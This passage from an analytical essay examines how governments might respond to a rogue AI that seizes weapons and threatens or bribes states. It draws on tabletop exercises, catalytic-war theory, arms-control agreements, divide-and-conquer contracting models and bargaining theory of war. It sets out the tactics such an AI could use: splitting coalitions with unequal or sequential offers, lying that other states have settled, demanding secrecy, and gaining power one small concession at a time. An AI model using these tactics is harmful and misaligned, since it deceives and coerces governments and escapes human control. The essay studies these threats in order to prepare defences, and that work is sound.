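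Three limits of the exercises bear on B's choice. They included only the American government, so no Chinese player could deny responsibility, refuse to help or ask for something in return. The players' confidence that they could work with China was never tested. The players also wanted to understand the AI's motives and psychology so that they could communicate with it, but it did not communicate and made no demands or offers. The exercises therefore provide no evidence on whether such officials would give in to an AI's demands. Finally, the attack ran through civilian systems in the United States, not through another country's arsenal.

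The organisers also settled attribution for the players by the second turn. A real government would more likely remain only partly sure who was responsible throughout the crisis, perhaps 60% or 90%, and its advisers would disagree about the figure. Smith and colleagues don't report how many players favoured each response. Their findings come from analysts who watched the sessions and reviewed the notes, and the scenario changed slightly between runs. The finding that attribution shaped the response seems solid, since it appeared in every group and makes sense in itself. But it is still unknown how many senior officials would choose war or cooperation at a given level of confidence.

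Girven, writing for the RAND team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in the wider series, so Robot Insurgency is a small part of it. RAND has since worked with officials outside the United States. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing Cabinet members. But each exercise still simulated only one government. A better test for this problem would put teams playing A and B in separate rooms and have someone play the AI, who could lie to both.

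### Catalytic war

Strategists have worried since the Cold War about catalytic war, in which a third party sets two powers against each other. The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction without being changed itself. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts with commentary, lists it as one of four ways Kahn thought a war could begin, along with accident, miscalculation and a deliberate first strike.

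Kahn asked how a country should react if submarine-launched missiles destroyed two of its cities and it could not tell which of several nations had fired them. He added that if one nation was the obvious candidate, a third power might run less risk in launching the attack. This is disturbing for A because the worse its relations with B are, the more readily B will blame it, and the more useful A's weapons will be to someone who wants to start a war between them. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) took up the subject in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* the same year.

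The AI in the three-party case differs somewhat from a catalyst, which wants to stay hidden so that the victim blames someone else. An extortionist wants the victim to know whose demands to meet, or at least to believe that meeting them will work. If the AI announces itself to B, A gains some evidence of its own innocence, which makes it harder for the AI to provoke a war between A and B later. But before B has told anyone about the threat, the AI could still warn that it will make A appear to attack if B refuses. B could weaken this threat by telling A and other governments at once, so the AI would have good reason to insist on secrecy.

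Kahn described a second danger, which he called "arranged accidents". A large power might fake a nuclear missile launch by a small one, then use this to justify an ultimatum or even to disarm the small power by force. If the deception was good enough, he thought, many people would applaud. Similarly, a powerful B that had always wanted to destroy A's arsenal could claim that a rogue AI had seized the weapons. A would therefore have reason to be suspicious if B offered to send officers to help, and might refuse an honest offer because it looked like preparation for an attack.

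Catalytic nuclear war has never happened. James Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, notes that many people considered it unworkable, but argues that technology is making it more plausible. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a shorter account based on that article, describes a "double-sided" version, in which a third party convinces each of two states that the other has attacked it. Johnson thinks leaders in a crisis would tend to assume the worst of each other and take less care to establish who was responsible.

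Johnson's best real example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister believed the report and replied on Twitter with a veiled nuclear threat, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was false, and the dispute went no further. The incident suggests that such a misunderstanding is easy to start, but it doesn't show that one would last once the two governments had talked. Johnson has to rely on invented scenarios to illustrate the danger of war itself.

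An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war", and that governments should therefore constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. The argument also applies to a catalyst, which can give B a reason to attack A but cannot make the decision for it. If the AI sets a short deadline, however, B has less time to confirm its suspicions and to work with A, so both q and s may be low when it has to choose. Refusing to act on the AI's timetable would help B, although this would be hard to do with missiles pointed at its cities.

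### The 1971 agreement on accidental and unauthorised launch

Governments have already tried to prevent a war over a weapon that its owner did not mean to use. Wohlstetter's collection records that the United States tried to discuss the risk of misunderstandings with the Soviet Union at a conference in Geneva in 1958, and that the Soviets refused. The two governments later reached a formal agreement during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), one working group dealt with exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another with improving the direct line between Washington and Moscow. Both governments signed the agreement in Washington on 30 September 1971, and it took effect that day, with no end date.

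Under Article 1, each side agreed to maintain and improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, "as it deems necessary". Article 2 requires the two sides to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The side that owns the weapon must make every effort to make it harmless or destroy it before it does damage.

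Article 3 also requires the two countries to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or related communications, if these could create a risk of war between them. Article 4 requires each country to give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each country to act in a way that reduces the chance that the other will misread its actions, and allows each to ask the other for information. Article 6 makes the direct line the main channel for urgent messages.

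Much of this would be useful to A and B. If an AI seized A's nuclear missiles, that would be at least an unauthorised incident, and A would have a duty to tell B at once. B would probably find an early warning more convincing than an explanation given after it had received the threat. Article 3 also shows that the negotiators had thought about interference with warning systems, though they did not say who might be behind it.

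But the agreement relies on the owner to deal with its own weapon, and a rogue AI may leave A unable to do that. The agreement does not require joint action, so A need not accept help from B, and B need not offer any. It does not provide for inspections, so B would have no agreed way to check A's account. It also does not commit B to hold its fire while A tries to recover control. Prompt notice under the agreement could raise q a little, but the agreement would do almost nothing to raise s above what A could achieve alone.

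The agreement also has no obligations concerning a third party that might make offers to the weapon's owner or the other government. B could notify A of the threat and still settle with the AI without breaking any article. The agreement covers only nuclear weapons and binds only two governments, so it would not help if the AI threatened a third country with American or Russian missiles.

On 15 September 1987, Washington and Moscow signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), whose preamble refers to war through "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". The American centre later operated similar communications links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to support arms control treaties. These links give officials a working channel before a crisis, much like the one the RAND players wanted with China. The incident channel with China that the United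 States announced in September 2026 may come to serve a similar purpose for AI.

A channel of this kind works best if both governments want to prevent the same disaster and differ only in what they know. If the AI has made B an attractive offer, B may know that A is innocent and still prefer to accept it. An agreement for that case would have to bind B as well as A. B might promise to disclose any offer from the AI and to delay both an attack and a separate deal for a fixed period while officers from both countries worked on the weapons together. In return, A would have to let B's officers in. Neither promise would be easy to keep under a credible threat of destruction, but the governments could at least negotiate them beforehand, when they do not yet know which of them will own the weapons and which will be the target.

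## Buying off a group one member at a time

A promise between A and B to disclose the AI's offers would cover only two governments. An AI that threatened many states would have a further advantage, because each state that settled would make resistance less worthwhile for the rest. The AI could therefore win over a whole group by offering it much less than it would lose by giving in. Economists call this kind of problem contracting with externalities: one party makes separate deals with several others, and each deal affects people who did not sign it. The theory grew out of a dispute in competition law, so its standard example is a monopolist making deals with customers rather than an AI making deals with states.

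### The monopolist and its customers

Suppose a more efficient rival will enter a monopolist's market only if it can sell to enough customers to cover its fixed costs. The monopolist can try to keep the rival out by paying customers to promise to buy from nobody else. Scholars of the Chicago School argued from the 1950s that no sensible firm would do this merely to exclude a rival. As Landeo explains in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust* (2012), they reasoned that customers would demand compensation for giving up the rival's lower prices, and that this would cost the monopolist more than it gained.

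Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley in 1991, and Segal and Whinston in 2000, found a gap in this argument. *Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) gives a version with two customers. Each customer gets 500 if the rival enters and 165 if it stays out, while the monopolist earns 450 more if the rival stays out. Compensating both customers would cost 670, more than the monopolist would gain. But the rival will enter only if it can sell to both, so the monopolist needs to pay only one of them a little more than 335. The other customer then also pays monopoly prices, without compensation.

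Divide-and-conquer offers are unequal offers that win over some members of a group so that the rest must accept worse terms. They can work even if nobody makes a mistake, because the customer who signs is slightly better off and the customer who doesn't can't stop the other from signing.

### Three states

Suppose three states, X, Y and Z, face a rogue AI. A state that resists gets 10 if both of the others resist, 6 if only one does, and 0 if it is alone. A state that settles gets only what the AI offers it, whatever the others do. The AI makes these offers, and all three states can see them:

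| State | Partners it can still count on | What it gets by resisting | What the AI offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y and Z | At most 10 | Just over 10 |
| Y | Z | At most 6 | Just over 6 |
| Z | None | 0 | Just over 0 |

X settles because resistance cannot give it more than 10, however loyal the others are. Y can work this out, so it expects at most one partner and settles for just over 6. Z can work out both decisions, so it expects it would be resisting alone and takes an offer barely better than nothing. The AI wins over all three for a total of about 16, although they would have had 30 between them if they had all resisted.

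The missing 14 is harm for which the AI never has to compensate anyone. When X leaves, Y and Z each fall from 10 to 6, a joint loss of 8. When Y leaves, Z loses its remaining 6. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies this problem for one principal (the party making the offers) and any number of agents. An earlier draft attributes the inefficiency of publicly observed offers entirely to the externalities that each deal imposes on those who do not sign. The principal only has to match what an agent would get by refusing, and each signature lowers that amount for the others. Segal (2003) continues this work.

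X, Y and Z started in identical positions, so the AI could have put them in any order, and any of them could have lost instead of Z. This should worry a state that hopes to get the first and best offer, but it may also tempt each state to contact the AI early.

The saving grows with the number of states the AI wants. If ten states resist, and each gets 1 for every partner that is still resisting, they get 90 in total, but the AI can buy them all for 45 by dealing with them one at a time. The first state always costs the full price, so an AI that needs only one country to host its data centres has to pay X just over 10 and saves nothing.

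### Two cheaper routes

The AI may not even need to pay 16. It could offer each state the same tiny amount, say 0.1. If X expects Y and Z to settle, it expects to be resisting alone, so it takes the 0.1. If Y and Z reason the same way, the AI buys off all three for a total of 0.3. But if each state expects the others to resist, all three refuse and get 10 each. As in the two-state assurance game, the offer works only if the states expect each other to settle.

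A state has to be very pessimistic about the others to accept a small offer. Suppose each of the other two will resist with probability p, independently of the other. Resisting then brings 10p² + 12p(1 − p) on average, or 12p − 2p². With an offer of 0.1, a state should resist as long as p is above about 0.8%. An offer of about 5.3 to each state, or 16 in total, raises this threshold to 48%. The unequal offers have the same total, but they succeed even if the states have no doubt about one another, whereas the equal offers need some doubt to succeed.

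Posner, Spier and Vermeule argue in *Divide and Conquer* (2010) that people use the phrase "divide and conquer" loosely for several related mechanisms, which they sort using the stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their 2009 draft, they describe two private motives that work against cooperation: the wish for safety and the wish for a short-run gain. In the two-state example, the first corresponds to the problem of trust, which the tiny equal offers exploit, and the second to the problem of temptation, which the offer of just over 10 to X creates.

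The other way for the AI to settle with every state for very little is to approach them in turn, so that each one knows what the earlier ones did. Suppose each settlement is worth more than 10 to the AI, and X refuses its first small offer. If Y also refuses, the AI will offer Z just over 10 to settle, which leaves X and Y with 6 each. Y will therefore accept just over 6. Z then has only X as a partner, so it also accepts just over 6, and X ends up alone with 0. X can foresee this, so it accepts almost nothing at the start. If Y then refused, the AI could offer Z just over 6 and leave Y alone with 0, so Y also accepts almost nothing. Z is then alone and does the same.

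The AI never makes the large offers, but X and Y have to believe that it would. If a settled state is worth only 8 to the AI, it will not pay 10 for Z after X and Y have refused, so X has no reason to accept a small offer. The AI can solve this by paying X just over 10, at a loss. Once X has settled, the AI would pay 6 for Z, so Y settles for almost nothing, and so does Z. The AI has then paid about 10 for three states that are worth 24 to it in total.

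In *Contracts and Externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2003) found a similar pattern in a more general model, where an agent's fallback improves with the number of agents who remain free. The principal first makes good offers to several agents at once, then approaches the others one by one with much worse offers, close to the lowest fallback of all. If the principal can return to the same agent repeatedly, the agents can sometimes hold it off for a while, but they always give in within a finite time and do worse than if they had all stayed free. Threatened states might benefit more from a delay than these agents do, because they could use the time to find and disable the AI.

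The order in which the AI approaches states may also matter. According to *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities*, a principal whose deals harm the other agents should negotiate with the stronger bargainer first. It can expect a large share of the gains from its later deal with the weaker one, which gives it a fallback in the harder talks. If that applies to states, the AI would not necessarily start with the most desperate governments, even though they would be the easiest to win over.

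### What students did with these offers

In theory, an adversary that can make unequal offers always wins if it has the resources to win over enough members. Landeo and Spier (2009) tested this in *Naked Exclusion* with groups of three students, one playing the seller and two the buyers. Some sellers had to offer both buyers the same payment, while others could offer different amounts. In some groups, the buyers could tell each other their plans before deciding, but did not have to keep to them.

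Unequal offers did not raise the seller's success rate when the buyers couldn't communicate. When the seller had to treat the buyers alike, talking helped them. They refused together more often, and the seller responded with more generous offers. When the seller could treat them differently, it made more divide-and-conquer offers to buyers who could talk than to those who couldn't, and it succeeded with them more often than a seller who had to treat them alike. Talking seems to have helped the buyers overcome distrust, but not the temptation of a better offer.

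Boone and colleagues added a version in which the seller made offers to one buyer at a time. In June 2010 they recruited 198 students in Copenhagen and used the payoffs of 500 and 165 described above. Each student played 20 rounds, with new partners drawn each round from a small pool. The seller succeeded if at least one buyer signed.

| How the seller made the offers | Predicted success | Actual success | Average payment when successful | Two buyers' combined earnings |
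|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same offer to both, at once | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | 53% | 286 | 791 |
| Different offers, at once | 100% | 59% | 254 | 755 |
| In turn, second buyer sees first offer | 100% | 81% | 248 | 658 |
| In turn, first offer secret | 100% | 74% | 261 | 693 |

The difference between 53% and 59% was not statistically significant. Making offers in turn did raise the success rate significantly, but keeping the first offer secret made no significant difference. The seller still had to pay about 250 for something that should have cost it 0 or 1.

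When sellers made unequal offers to two buyers at the same time, only about 27% of the pairs of offers followed the divide-and-conquer strategy of offering one buyer more than 335 points and the other almost nothing. These pairs succeeded 72% of the time, but sellers earned an average of 119 points from them, compared with 183 from other pairs. Buyers refused nearly three in ten of the offers above 335, although signing would have left them better off whatever the other buyer did. Perhaps some were unwilling to make the other buyer lose 335 points for the sake of a few extra points for themselves.

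First buyers almost never accepted a payment of 35 or less. Boone and colleagues compare this with the ultimatum game, in which people often reject a small share of the money even though they then get nothing. The refusals also made financial sense. In the version with a visible first offer, the second buyer signed only 51% of the time after the first refused. A first buyer who refused therefore got 500 in 49% of cases and 165 in the rest. That averages about 329, as much as signing for a payment of 164 would have given. Sellers were partly responsible for the low signing rate, because after a refusal they offered the second buyer more than 335 only 64% of the time.

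X might have similar grounds for refusing a tiny offer. The argument that X should give in holds only if the AI is certain to make the next offer and Y and Z are certain to accept it, so doubt about any of them is enough to make refusal worthwhile. An AI would probably be more consistent than a student seller, though Y and Z might be no more predictable than student buyers.

In a survey, Landeo summarizes the work by Boone and colleagues differently, reporting that unequal offers help the seller only if they are made both one at a time and in private. This matches the results of an earlier experiment by Boone and colleagues, in which every student first played the version with equal offers. They treat their later results as replacing the earlier ones. They suggest that buyers who had done well under equal offers may have come to expect good outcomes, and so were harder to split. If so, a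 group that has already refused an adversary together may be harder to break up than one would expect from the payoffs.

In *An experimental study of exclusive contracts*, Smith (2011) varied the number of buyers, with every buyer getting the same offer. The number of buyers had no significant effect. Sellers succeeded less often when they needed a larger fraction of the buyers to sign, and when the buyers could talk to each other. This is mildly encouraging for large coalitions, provided that they can survive a few departures. In the three-state example, if two resisters do as well as three, so that each gets 10, the AI has to pay X and Y 10 each, and its total rises from 16 to 20.

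The stakes in these experiments were small. In Copenhagen, the difference between a competitive market and a monopoly was worth less than 7 Danish kroner (under one euro) to a buyer in each round. Evidence from real markets is scarce and mixed. Boone and colleagues cite one study in which exclusive contracts harmed consumers and others in which they helped, and real firms may have honest reasons for such contracts. The experiments support the claim that offers made in turn can break up a group, but their success rates are weak evidence of how often governments would give in.

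### Defences the states could prepare

The states could pledge to resist and agree on a penalty for settling. In the three-state example, a penalty of 5 would raise what the AI must offer to 15 for X, 11 for Y and 5 for Z. The total of 31 is more than the 30 the states would have by resisting together. But someone has to collect the penalty. If only states that are still resisting can collect it, Z will escape it once X and Y have settled, and X and Y can expect to escape it if they think Z will settle too.

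The states could solve this by each depositing 5 in advance with a custodian who keeps the money of any state that settles. The AI would then have to pay about 15 in total, instead of almost nothing, even if it made its offers in turn. The deposits would discourage settling more if the custodian gave the forfeited ones to the states still resisting. A state left resisting alone would then receive 10, as much as it gets in the full coalition, and keep its own 5. The AI would have to offer each state more than 15, or more than 45 in all.

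Deposits are a strong defence on paper because they make it attractive to be the last state resisting. But no sum of money would make up for being the only state left for the AI to attack, so the deposits might have to be something useful in that position, such as air defences, troops or food. The custodian would also have to be someone the AI could not reach or bribe. Wartime allies have promised one another not to make a separate peace, usually without any deposit.

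Open disclosure of offers can help the AI, even though it seems an obvious defence. In the three-state example, Z gives in because it knows what the AI has offered X and Y. If Z did not know, it might refuse in the hope that another state would too. In their 2007 working paper, Landeo and Spier found that secret offers weakened the seller. Boone and colleagues also ran a version in which the seller made both offers at once and neither buyer knew the other's offer. The sellers succeeded about as often as before but paid significantly less than when they had to make equal offers.

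Disclosure is more useful against lies. The tiny equal offers work only if each state is almost sure that the others will settle, and the AI may be able to create this belief by telling every government that the others have already signed. A government that can check this with its partners is much harder to fool. The states also need to know about an offer to answer it with a better one, which the buyers in Copenhagen couldn't do. A rule that members report offers before replying would be better than one that lets them report a finished deal, though a government that wanted to settle would be the least likely to obey it.

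The states cannot make the AI treat them alike, but they can counter unequal offers with an equal-treatment clause, which requires any member that receives a favour to share it equally with the others. X would keep only a third of whatever the AI gave it, so the AI would have to give X more than 30 to make settling better than resisting. The clause is harder to apply to protection from attack or a promise of safety for a president. The AI could also still threaten members as selectively as it makes them offers. The clause would not reduce pessimism either. The sellers who had to treat both buyers alike still succeeded 53% of the time, so the states would also need regular and trusted communication.

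Finally, the other states could pay the most tempted member to stay. Y and Z would together lose 8 if X left, so they could offer X up to 8 to remain, and the AI would have to offer X more than 18 instead of more than 10. If X left anyway, Z could offer Y up to 6 to stay, since it would lose that much if Y left too, and the AI would have to pay about 12 for the last two states. Its total would again be 30. If states can freely compensate one another, the AI must therefore pay for all the harm it does to them.

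Side payments would be difficult to arrange in practice. X has an incentive to exaggerate what the AI has offered it, and a state that was never tempted may pretend to be. Y may also leave the whole payment to Z. And the payments work only if Y and Z have something that X wants as much as the AI's offer. Still, side payments have an advantage over penalties, because X has no reason to hide its temptation from partners who will reward it for staying. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American offer of computing capacity to countries that admitted its auditors was a side payment, although it failed to win over more than a dozen of them.

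Those who would benefit from resistance can also encourage it by speaking to the people who have to decide. Landeo and Spier (2012), in *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*, added a fourth player to represent the rival whom the seller wanted to keep out. Buyers refused together more often when this player could send them messages. For threatened states, the equivalent might be a country that the AI has not yet approached but would probably threaten next. That country could remind the others what they would lose by settling.

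### What an AI might change

None of these models or experiments involved a rogue AI, so any application to one is an inference. A human seller usually has to choose between public and private offers, or accept whatever the market allows. An AI with a private channel to every government could choose what to disclose to each one. It might show Z good evidence that X had settled, hide X's terms from Y, and tell X that nobody else knew about the deal. Secrecy weakened the sellers in Landeo and Spier's experiment, but those sellers could not mix secrecy and disclosure in this way.

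The AI could also negotiate with all the governments at once and return to any that refused, as the principal does in part of Genicot and Ray's model. Segal considered a principal whose deal with each agent depends on the others' replies, and found that the principal could threaten anyone who refused with the harshest possible punishment. A human negotiator would struggle to run such a scheme with thirty governments, but an AI might manage it easily if the governments believed it would do as it said.

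A more important change is that the AI might need very little effort to provide its favours. The monopolist in Copenhagen could not afford to pay both buyers 335. But if the favour is a medical discovery or a piece of software, an AI that has produced it for one state can give it to thirty with almost no extra effort. The penalties and side payments described above might raise the total it must offer from 16 to 30 without changing its decision. Offers made in turn also become more dangerous when favours are this easy to provide, because X would have good reason to believe that the AI would offer whatever it took to win over Y and Z.

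If an AI really gave each state more than 10, no state would be worse off by that state's own estimate. The remaining objections to settling would be that the states had misjudged what they were giving up, that the AI would break its promises, or that the deals would harm people whom none of the negotiating governments represented. Contracts among the states can do little about any of these problems.

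Some favours lose their value when everybody has them. A government that accepts an AI's help with its weapons to get ahead of a rival gains much less if the rival receives the same help. An AI that relies on such favours cannot give them to everyone without making them less attractive, so equal-treatment clauses would hurt it more than an AI that offers sanctions relief or a cure for a disease, which keep their value when shared. States may therefore find it easier to stay united against offers of military advantage than against offers of things their people badly need.

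Who makes the offer may matter too. Landeo and Spier's buyers accepted more often when a person had chosen the offer than when a computer had generated it, and Landeo thinks people respond to a human seller with feelings of fairness and reciprocity. Governments might therefore be more willing to refuse an AI's offer. But the computer in the experiment had no intentions, while a rogue AI would have aims and could choose to appear generous, so the result may not apply to it.

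## Whether a rogue AI would keep a separate deal

Most of the examples so far have valued the AI's favours as if it were certain to deliver them, but it may have no reason to do so once nobody can resist it. Political scientists have studied similar doubts about promises between states, mainly to explain why wars happen.

### Why wars happen when a bargain would be cheaper

The bargaining model of war starts with two sides that want the same thing and could divide it. War is a gamble for the whole prize, and it destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each side then expects 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40, such as 50 each. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under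 very broad conditions and asked what stops rational leaders from reaching them.

He found two main answers. Governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reason to bluff about both, so each may misjudge what the other will accept. Or they may agree about all the facts and still face a commitment problem. Some scholars add disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a holy site, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that these are commitment problems too. Two states could draw lots for the site, with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser could refuse to accept the result.

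Learning more about the AI would help a government avoid misjudging it, but might not make a deal more attractive. Powell points out that after Hitler broke the Munich agreement, Britain became more willing to fight because it understood him better.

### A promise from a party that is growing stronger

Powell considers two sides that share a benefit arriving every year, where one side is weak now but expects to become strong. To prevent an attack, the weak side must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting today. It can hand over all of this year's benefit and promise a share of later ones. But once it is strong, it will want to keep more, and the rival will have to accept anything slightly better than fighting from its weaker position, so the rival should not believe a promise of more than that. If this year's benefit and the believable part of the promise are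 together worth less than fighting now, the side that is strong today does better to fight at once.

In a deal with a rogue AI, the AI is the party whose power grows. Suppose for now that the threatened states act as one and that the stake is worth 100, with 20 falling this year and 80 in all later years. Resisting now gives the states an even chance of winning everything, with losses of 10 either way, so it is worth 40 on average. If they settle and the AI grows for a year, their chance drops to 10%. Resisting then would win them 8 on average, a tenth of the remaining 80, with the same losses of 10. The states would not fight, so the AI would not have to concede anything. Settling is therefore worth at most this year's 20, and the states should resist together now.

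The AI might regret this as much as the states do. If a war would also leave the AI 10 worse off, it too would expect to get 40 from fighting, so it would prefer a deal that gave the states 45 over the years and left it with 55. But it would have to hand over 25 of that 45 after it had lost any reason to do so.

How much growth the states can tolerate depends on how well they could still fight a year later:

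| States' chance of winning next year | What the AI must then concede | Value of settling now | Value of resisting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 40% | 22 | 42 | 40 |
| 30% | 14 | 34 | 40 |
| 10% | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Settling is at least as good as resisting only if next year's chance of winning is 37.5% or more. Under Powell's general condition for sides that care a good deal about the future, fighting is certain to be better if the fall in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, is larger than the share that a war destroys. If a war destroys a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. The states can also wait too long. If their chance is already below 30%, resisting is worth less than the 20 they could get this year, so they should settle.

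This argument holds even if the AI is not malicious and its motives are known. In Fearon's account, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. The prospect of meeting again does little to restrain the two sides. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation cannot deter either of them, because the victim would be dead.

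The states also have a commitment problem. If they could bind themselves to fight next year even with a 10% chance of winning, the AI would expect 62 from that fight (90% of 80, minus the 10 it would lose by fighting) and would concede up to 18 to avoid it. Settling would then be worth 38 to the states, almost as much as resisting now. But the AI would know that when next year came, the states would not want to start a war with a negative expected value for them.

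Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth making, because once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy. Fearon does not think fear of Russia's growing power caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down.

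According to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), the models of Fearon and Powell predict that a rising state will avoid war, since peace gives it time to grow. The paper gives Germany and Japan in the Second World War as counterexamples. But if the prediction holds for a rogue AI, the AI has strong reason to be peaceful and pay on time while it is growing, so a year of kept promises would be very weak evidence that it would keep them the next year.

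The infrastructure that the AI wants in return would also make it stronger, which raises another difficulty. Powell reports a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military power. If each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight. The rising side makes one demand after another, each just small enough that the other would rather give way than fight. War breaks out only if a single concession would change the odds abruptly, and Powell argues that the change would have to be fairly large. An AI that asked for one server hall at a time might therefore never give governments an obvious moment to refuse.

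### Why one small state may still settle

Now suppose ten equal states share the same stake. Each has 2 at stake this year and 8 later, and each loses 1 by resisting. If all ten resist, they have a 50% chance of winning, so each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1, or 4. Suppose instead that one state settles, and the other nine's chance of winning falls only to 48%. The state that settled keeps its 2 for certain and avoids the loss from fighting. It also keeps its 8 if the others win, so it can expect 2 + 0.48 × 8, or 5.84.

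So the state does better by settling, even though it fully expects the AI to break the deal after a year. It would resist only if its departure cut the others' chance of success to 25% or less, and few small states have that much effect. If all ten states reason this way, none resists and each ends up with 2 instead of 4.

Governments may therefore fail to hold the group together by warning one another that the AI is a liar, even if the warning is true and they all believe it. It would help more if the victors could deny the later 8 to a state that had settled. That state would then get only 2, and would do better to resist as long as it thought the chance of joint victory was above 30%. But the victors would find it hard to protect nine countries from a rogue AI while leaving the tenth exposed, and they might not want to.

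### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have different goals, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. It excludes much stronger systems because they would have no need to bargain. It concludes that war would be more likely than it usually is between human adversaries.

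One reason is that the AI's chance of winning would probably rise. Language models become more accurate at a predictable rate as developers use more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help to build better ones. Goldstein thinks sudden growth is especially dangerous because it leaves the other side little time to arm, find allies or reach an agreement. His evidence on growth concerns performance on tests, and accuracy at predicting text is very different from skill at winning wars. Still, the worked example only requires the other side's chance of winning to fall from 50% to below 37.5% in a year, which is not an extreme assumption when the adversary can improve its own software.

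Goldstein also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and people may be so confident that they see no need to negotiate. This could lead governments to refuse a deal they should consider or accept one they should refuse.

His third concern is the lack of focal points, the obvious stopping places that let enemies limit a war without a formal agreement, such as a river, a border, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These work best when each side has something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so fear of losing its own would not give it a reason to keep a promise to spare the cities of a state that had made a deal.

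Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, preventing AI systems from improving AI, and measuring their abilities better. He also suggests creating similarities between the two sides, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or by publishing the "price lists" that Leo Szilard proposed in 1955. In such a list, each human city might correspond to a computing cluster. Most of these measures have to be in place before an AI escapes control, but a price list could still work afterwards if states knew where the clusters were.

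His model has only two sides, humanity and AI, so it can explain why humanity might choose to fight early but cannot show whether governments would do so together. In the ten-state example, the same growth that makes early resistance right for the group also makes each state want to settle.

### Reasons for and against trusting its promises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against trusting an AI's promises in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine people bargaining with a young AI while it can still be shut down. They argue that people keep promises partly because evolution gave them an instinct for it, a crude but useful way of protecting their reputations. An AI with a different origin would probably lack that instinct, and it would have no practical reason to keep its word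 once nobody could punish it.

They add that even a sincere promise might not help. People can't examine an AI and tell whether its commitment will last once it becomes much more capable, and any tool the AI offers for checking may be a trick. They compare this to buying a used car from a salesman who knows which customers can't tell a working car from a broken one. Two programs that can read each other's code can check each other's commitments more reliably, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe one that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will too. Governments can't read an AI in this way.

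Their historical examples are European colonists who broke treaties with Native Americans, and the East India Company, which helped Mir Jafar become ruler of Bengal and soon ruled it in his place. They concede that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements, and that some rulers rewarded their foreign supporters generously. The Tlaxcalans, whose privileges faded over several decades, fall somewhere in between. These cases show that a stronger party often cheats, but everyone involved had human instincts about promises, so the cases are weak evidence about whether an AI would keep a deal.

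Shulman imagined a rogue AI arguing to governments that they could trust it because it might give up almost nothing by keeping its word, so even a slight preference for honesty would be enough. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, an AI with no such preference would not give up even a small amount when it could lie instead. That seems right, so the argument depends on whether the AI cares about its promises at all. The AI may also have more to lose by keeping its word, because a country left free could later join its enemies or build a rival AI.

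The AI might also want a reputation for keeping its deals, so that other states will settle. Suppose it would gain 5 by breaking its deal with one state, but lose 3 for each other state it still hoped to win over, because those states would become warier. It would keep the deal while at least two such states remained, and break it once only one was left. A state that has settled is therefore safest while others are holding out, and each further settlement brings the AI closer to breaking the deal. A government that settles early has some reason to expect the AI to keep its word, but only for a while. If governments can foresee when the AI will start cheating, its record before then will also reassure them less.

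A third possibility is that the AI delivers its side of the bargain at once. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends giving priority to deals that people can complete and verify soon, rather than trying to make their long-term promises more credible. The paper is about whether an AI can trust humans, but the same advice would suit a government dealing with an AI. In the worked example, settling would be better than resisting if the AI delivered benefits worth more than 40 in the first year, even if it conceded nothing afterwards. Researchers could test a medicine before the government handed over anything in return, but software would be harder to check. An AI can't deliver safety in advance, because it would have to keep a promise not to attack for as long as it was able to attack.

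### Agreements with AI systems that are still weak

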